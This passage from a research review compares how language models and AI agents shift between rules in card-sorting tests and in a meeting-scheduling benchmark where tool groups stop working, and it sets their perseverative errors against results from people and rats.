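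De Langis and colleagues gave six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters a text version of the test in 30 wordings. They left out reasoning because people normally do the test quickly. The models were right on 27% to 44% of trials, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. Always sorting by the same attribute would be right on about a third of trials. Accuracy didn't improve the longer a rule stayed in force, and it fell as the conversation went on. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

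These results agree fairly well with the answer-only results of Hao and colleagues. Leaving out reasoning makes sense for a comparison with people's quick responses, but the results are less informative about a deployed system that can reason.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These three models failed some of the earlier conditions but beat 120 people here, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that every prompt listed the model's previous choices and their results. Of the two other models, o4-mini beat people and DeepSeek-R1 only matched them. Both are built to reason before answering, so reasoning doesn't guarantee an advantage over people. Developers have since replaced all the models in these three studies, so the results are now more useful for showing what affects shifting than for ranking models.

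### Why a good learner makes perseverative errors

In the study by Li and colleagues, every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern. A nearly perfect learner would be expected to show the same pattern as these models, so it is not necessarily a sign of rigidity.

A learner can't know that the rule has changed until the old rule fails, so each hidden change causes at least one perseverative error. Two rules then remain, and a learner that picks one at random is wrong half the time, which adds an average of 0.5 non-perseverative errors per change. Over five changes, an ideal learner would therefore make 5 perseverative errors and 2.5 others, plus about one more while searching for the first rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with text input and reasoning, came close to this, with 6.3 perseverative errors and 2.0 others per session.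 Because most of even an ideal learner's errors are perseverative, the number of perseverative errors per change is more informative than their share of all errors.

The answer-only sessions contain a much better example of perseveration. GPT-4o completed the first rule in three of its ten text sessions, after an average of 12 trials, which left 52 trials. It averaged 11.6 perseverative errors over all ten sessions. These errors can occur only after the rule changes, so the three sessions must have averaged about 39. A model that followed the old rule for all 52 remaining trials would also make about 39 errors, because the old rule leads to the right card on a quarter of trials by coincidence. GPT-4o therefore seems to have kept the old rule to the end. With reasoning, it made 7.6 perseverative errors per session, or fewer than two per rule change.

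### Ambiguous cards and newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten later models and 11 people on card sorting in March 2026. A rule now ended after five correct matches in a row. The easier version had three possible rules, and the harder one added the card's background colour as a fourth. Each rule's score is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, or zero if the model never completed it. The table shows average scores for six of the models. The people in this table could see all their earlier choices and feedback, as the models could.

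| | Text, three rules | Text, four rules | Images, three rules | Images, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

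A learner scores 0.86 on the three-rule version if it makes one error at each of the five hidden changes and no others. Gemini 3 Pro did this in all three of its image sessions. It never chose the wrong one of the two remaining rules, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. It may have picked cards that fitted both rules, or worked out the order of the rules.

Other models could shift in one version of the task but not in another. GLM 4.5V handled three rules well in text. With four, it still found the first rule in fewer than seven guesses on average, but it completed only three of the eight rules. Once feedback had ruled out at least one rule, 68% of its choices were rules already ruled out, compared with 2% in the easier version. The weaker models also failed in a different way, often drifting away from a rule they had found.

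The harder version varied the number of ambiguous cards, on which more than one attribute leads to the same choice. In one variant no cards were ambiguous, in the second only the first card under a new rule was, and in the third every card after the first was. A card that fits both the old rule and the new one is the opposite of a conflict trial, so by prediction 4, more of these cards should slow shifts. Haznitrama and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three variants, so their results can't test this.

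One test added automatic notes that listed the model's recent choices and the result of each. The notes seemed to help most on tasks with images and four rules, although even there the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The notes only repeated information already in the context, so if the benefit is real, a model can fail to shift because it doesn't make good use of feedback it has already received.

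### When an agent's tools stop working

In card sorting, the whole task is to find the rule, whereas an agent doing a job has to notice a change while working on something else. Ye (2026) tested this in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* by asking agents to schedule meetings. Each agent had three groups of five tools for finding a free time. The tools all did the same thing and differed only in their names and descriptions, but only one group worked at any moment. Tools from the other groups returned only a failure message.

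Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways. In one copy, A started working again instead of B. In another, C worked for the first time. In the third, B kept working. The three copies had identical histories up to that point, so the third served as a control, showing what the agent would have done without a change. After another 25 turns, Ye split each of the two changed copies again in the same way.

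The table gives results for the 25 turns after the first split, averaged over 16 sessions. The first number in each cell is the share of the agent's scheduling calls that went to the working group. The second is the share of turns on which the agent completed the task.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52%, 98% | 52%, 100% | 25%, 87% |
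| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86%, 94% | 53%, 75% | 40%, 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 40%, 100% | 82%, 99% | 17%, 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70%, 80% | 74%, 74% | 23%, 39% |

MiMo probably preferred A all along, since it sent only 40% of its calls to B in the control, where B kept working. Without that control, MiMo would seem to shift very well when A returns. Change did hurt DeepSeek's performance, since both kinds of change reduced the share of its calls that went to the working group.

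Every model had the most trouble with C. The agents had no experience of C working, and any attempt to use it had failed. In the terms Nilsson and colleagues use for rats, this is learned non-reward rather than learned irrelevance. Ye also had GPT-5.5 repeat part of the test with the groups in different roles, and the model still did worst with whichever group was new.

### Two ways to fail

Ye distinguishes two patterns. In *concentration*, the agent settles on one group and keeps calling it after that group stops working. In *retention*, the agent calls the group that works but also keeps calling others.

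GPT-5.5 shows retention, which explains how it completed most tasks despite a very low shifting score. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that calls one tool from the working group and one from another group on every turn has a share of 0.5, so after three changes it scores 0.5³, or about 0.13. It still completes every task, because a turn counts as complete if at least one of the scheduling tools worked and the agent did the rest of the job properly. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 over all the endings. Even when B kept working, it scored only 0.28, so most of the loss came from its habit of calling several groups rather than from the change.

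This habit is arguably sensible. An agent that can't tell which service will fail next gains some protection by trying two of them. The extra calls carried no penalty in this test, but in real use they would take time and money.

Concentration is closer to perseveration, but an agent can perseverate only if it first settled on the old group. Ye therefore counted the sessions in which a model sent at least 80% of its calls to B just before C took over. DeepSeek did so in 12 of 16 sessions, Gemini in 10, and GPT-5.5 and MiMo in only two each. When the models then left out the working group in these sessions, DeepSeek favored B 100% of the time and Gemini 93%. MiMo's failures look more like trouble forming a set than trouble leaving one, as does the slow ID learning of some rats with brain damage.

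The agents' written reasoning shows how a change can go unnoticed. In one session, DeepSeek settled on A at the start and kept using it after both B and C took over. On one turn, it tried two tools from A, noted that all had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email. In another session, MiMo responded to the change by making more than twice as many calls, all to A and B and none to C.

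DeepSeek, MiMo and GPT-5.5 behaved similarly in a second agent program, with four sessions each. Claude Opus 4.8 resembled GPT-5.5 when C was new, completing 99% of turns while sending only 34% of its calls to C. When A returned, it sent 97% of its calls to A. The Claude figures come from only six sessions.

### An instruction to switch

Ye then added an instruction to keep using whichever tool had worked most recently, to change groups as soon as it failed, and not to mix groups within a turn. The table shows the average shifting score and how often the agent left out the working group when C was new.

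| Model | Score, usual prompt | Score, with instruction | C left out, usual prompt | C left out, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The two stronger models changed a lot, while the two weaker ones barely changed. In one DeepSeek session with the instruction, the agent tried B, then A, then C on the turn when C took over, and it used only C after that.

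GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates how much better it became at shifting, because the instruction also banned mixing groups, and mixing had been the main reason for its low score. The last two columns are a fairer measure, and GPT-5.5 had less room to improve on them than DeepSeek did. To separate the effects, a researcher could give some agents only the advice to switch and others only the ban on mixing.

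More informative failure messages didn't help. Ye changed the message for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek to describe the tool as temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 with the new message and 0.06 with the old one, and DeepSeek's average also hardly moved, although each model had only four or five sessions with the new message. Telling the models what to do about an unavailable tool was enough, at least for the stronger ones. Ye didn't test the most direct instruction, naming the group that now worked, which would correspond to telling people exactly which cues to use.

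The way the tools were described also affected how many groups agents used. In two other tasks, Ye presented the groups either as rival providers of the same information or as complementary parts of one service. Agents used fewer groups in 53 of 64 matched comparisons when they were presented as rivals. This raised the scores of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo, but in one of the tasks Gemini mostly settled on a group that didn't work.

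### Neither test changes the dimension on new material

None of these experiments measures a shift cost as the rat studies define it. In card sorting, the relevant dimension changes, but the colours, shapes and numbers stay the same, and the instructions often list the possible rules. After the first few changes, the model is choosing among rules it has already used, like the chimpanzees and children in the shelf task. These experiments also lack an ID shift for comparison, as do the studies of corrected preference models.

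The agent test, by contrast, has a good control, but its three groups of tools are more like three exemplars on one dimension. When A starts working again instead of B, the change is a reversal. An ED shift would require a different feature of the tools, such as whether they take a date range or a single day, to become decisive after many turns in which only the provider mattered.

A search of arXiv found no total-change ED test of a language model, though one may exist under another name. The closest recent work is *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), in which agents explore an environment whose hidden rule changes partway through. Six models did better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points immediately after it and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels at the end. However, a new rule on the same dimension might have caused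 the same loss.

*SWE-Shift* (2026), one of two other benchmarks that are closer to ordinary work, changes the conditions of a coding task while an agent is working on it. All 17 systems scored 0% when a change to a tool, permission or session protocol made earlier calls invalid. Agents also had to find the new interface and keep the rest of the session intact, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that an agent kept calling the old tool. The strongest systems did much better with some other types of change, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8% on one of them.

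*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes terminal tasks that agents have solved and makes an assumption behind each solution false, while keeping the task solvable. An agent's recovery doesn't depend simply on whether it observes the change. This fits the poor results of the "unavailable" messages.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measured attention inside language models, meaning how much weight a network gives to different parts of its input. After a change of context, attention moved more toward the relevant parts in sessions where the model drew the right inference than in sessions where it didn't. This resembles the shift of attention in theories of human learning, but the result is a correlation and doesn't show that the shift caused the success.

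### How far prediction 5 holds

Both halves of prediction 5 are correct when the rule or tool changes. Gemini 3 Pro shifted about as fast as the task allowed, without any change to its weights. GPT-4o apparently never stopped using its first rule when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning made the largest difference in card sorting, and a specific instruction made the largest difference for the stronger agents.

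The evidence is weaker for the more detailed expectations. A useful instruction worked better than a clearer error message, as the human experiments would suggest, but no study compared naming the new rule with reporting an error. MiMo and Gemini kept leaving out the working tools despite a clear instruction. An old preference may have survived, as sometimes happens in people, or the models may just be bad at following such instructions. None of these studies tested whether the old preference came back in a new session, or whether approval of long, correct answers makes a model neglect correctness.

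Among preference models, these results matter mainly for those that write out a judgment before choosing. Developers would need to test an instruction such as "ignore length" on conflict trials with the model they use, because Ye's instruction nearly doubled DeepSeek's score but barely changed MiMo's.
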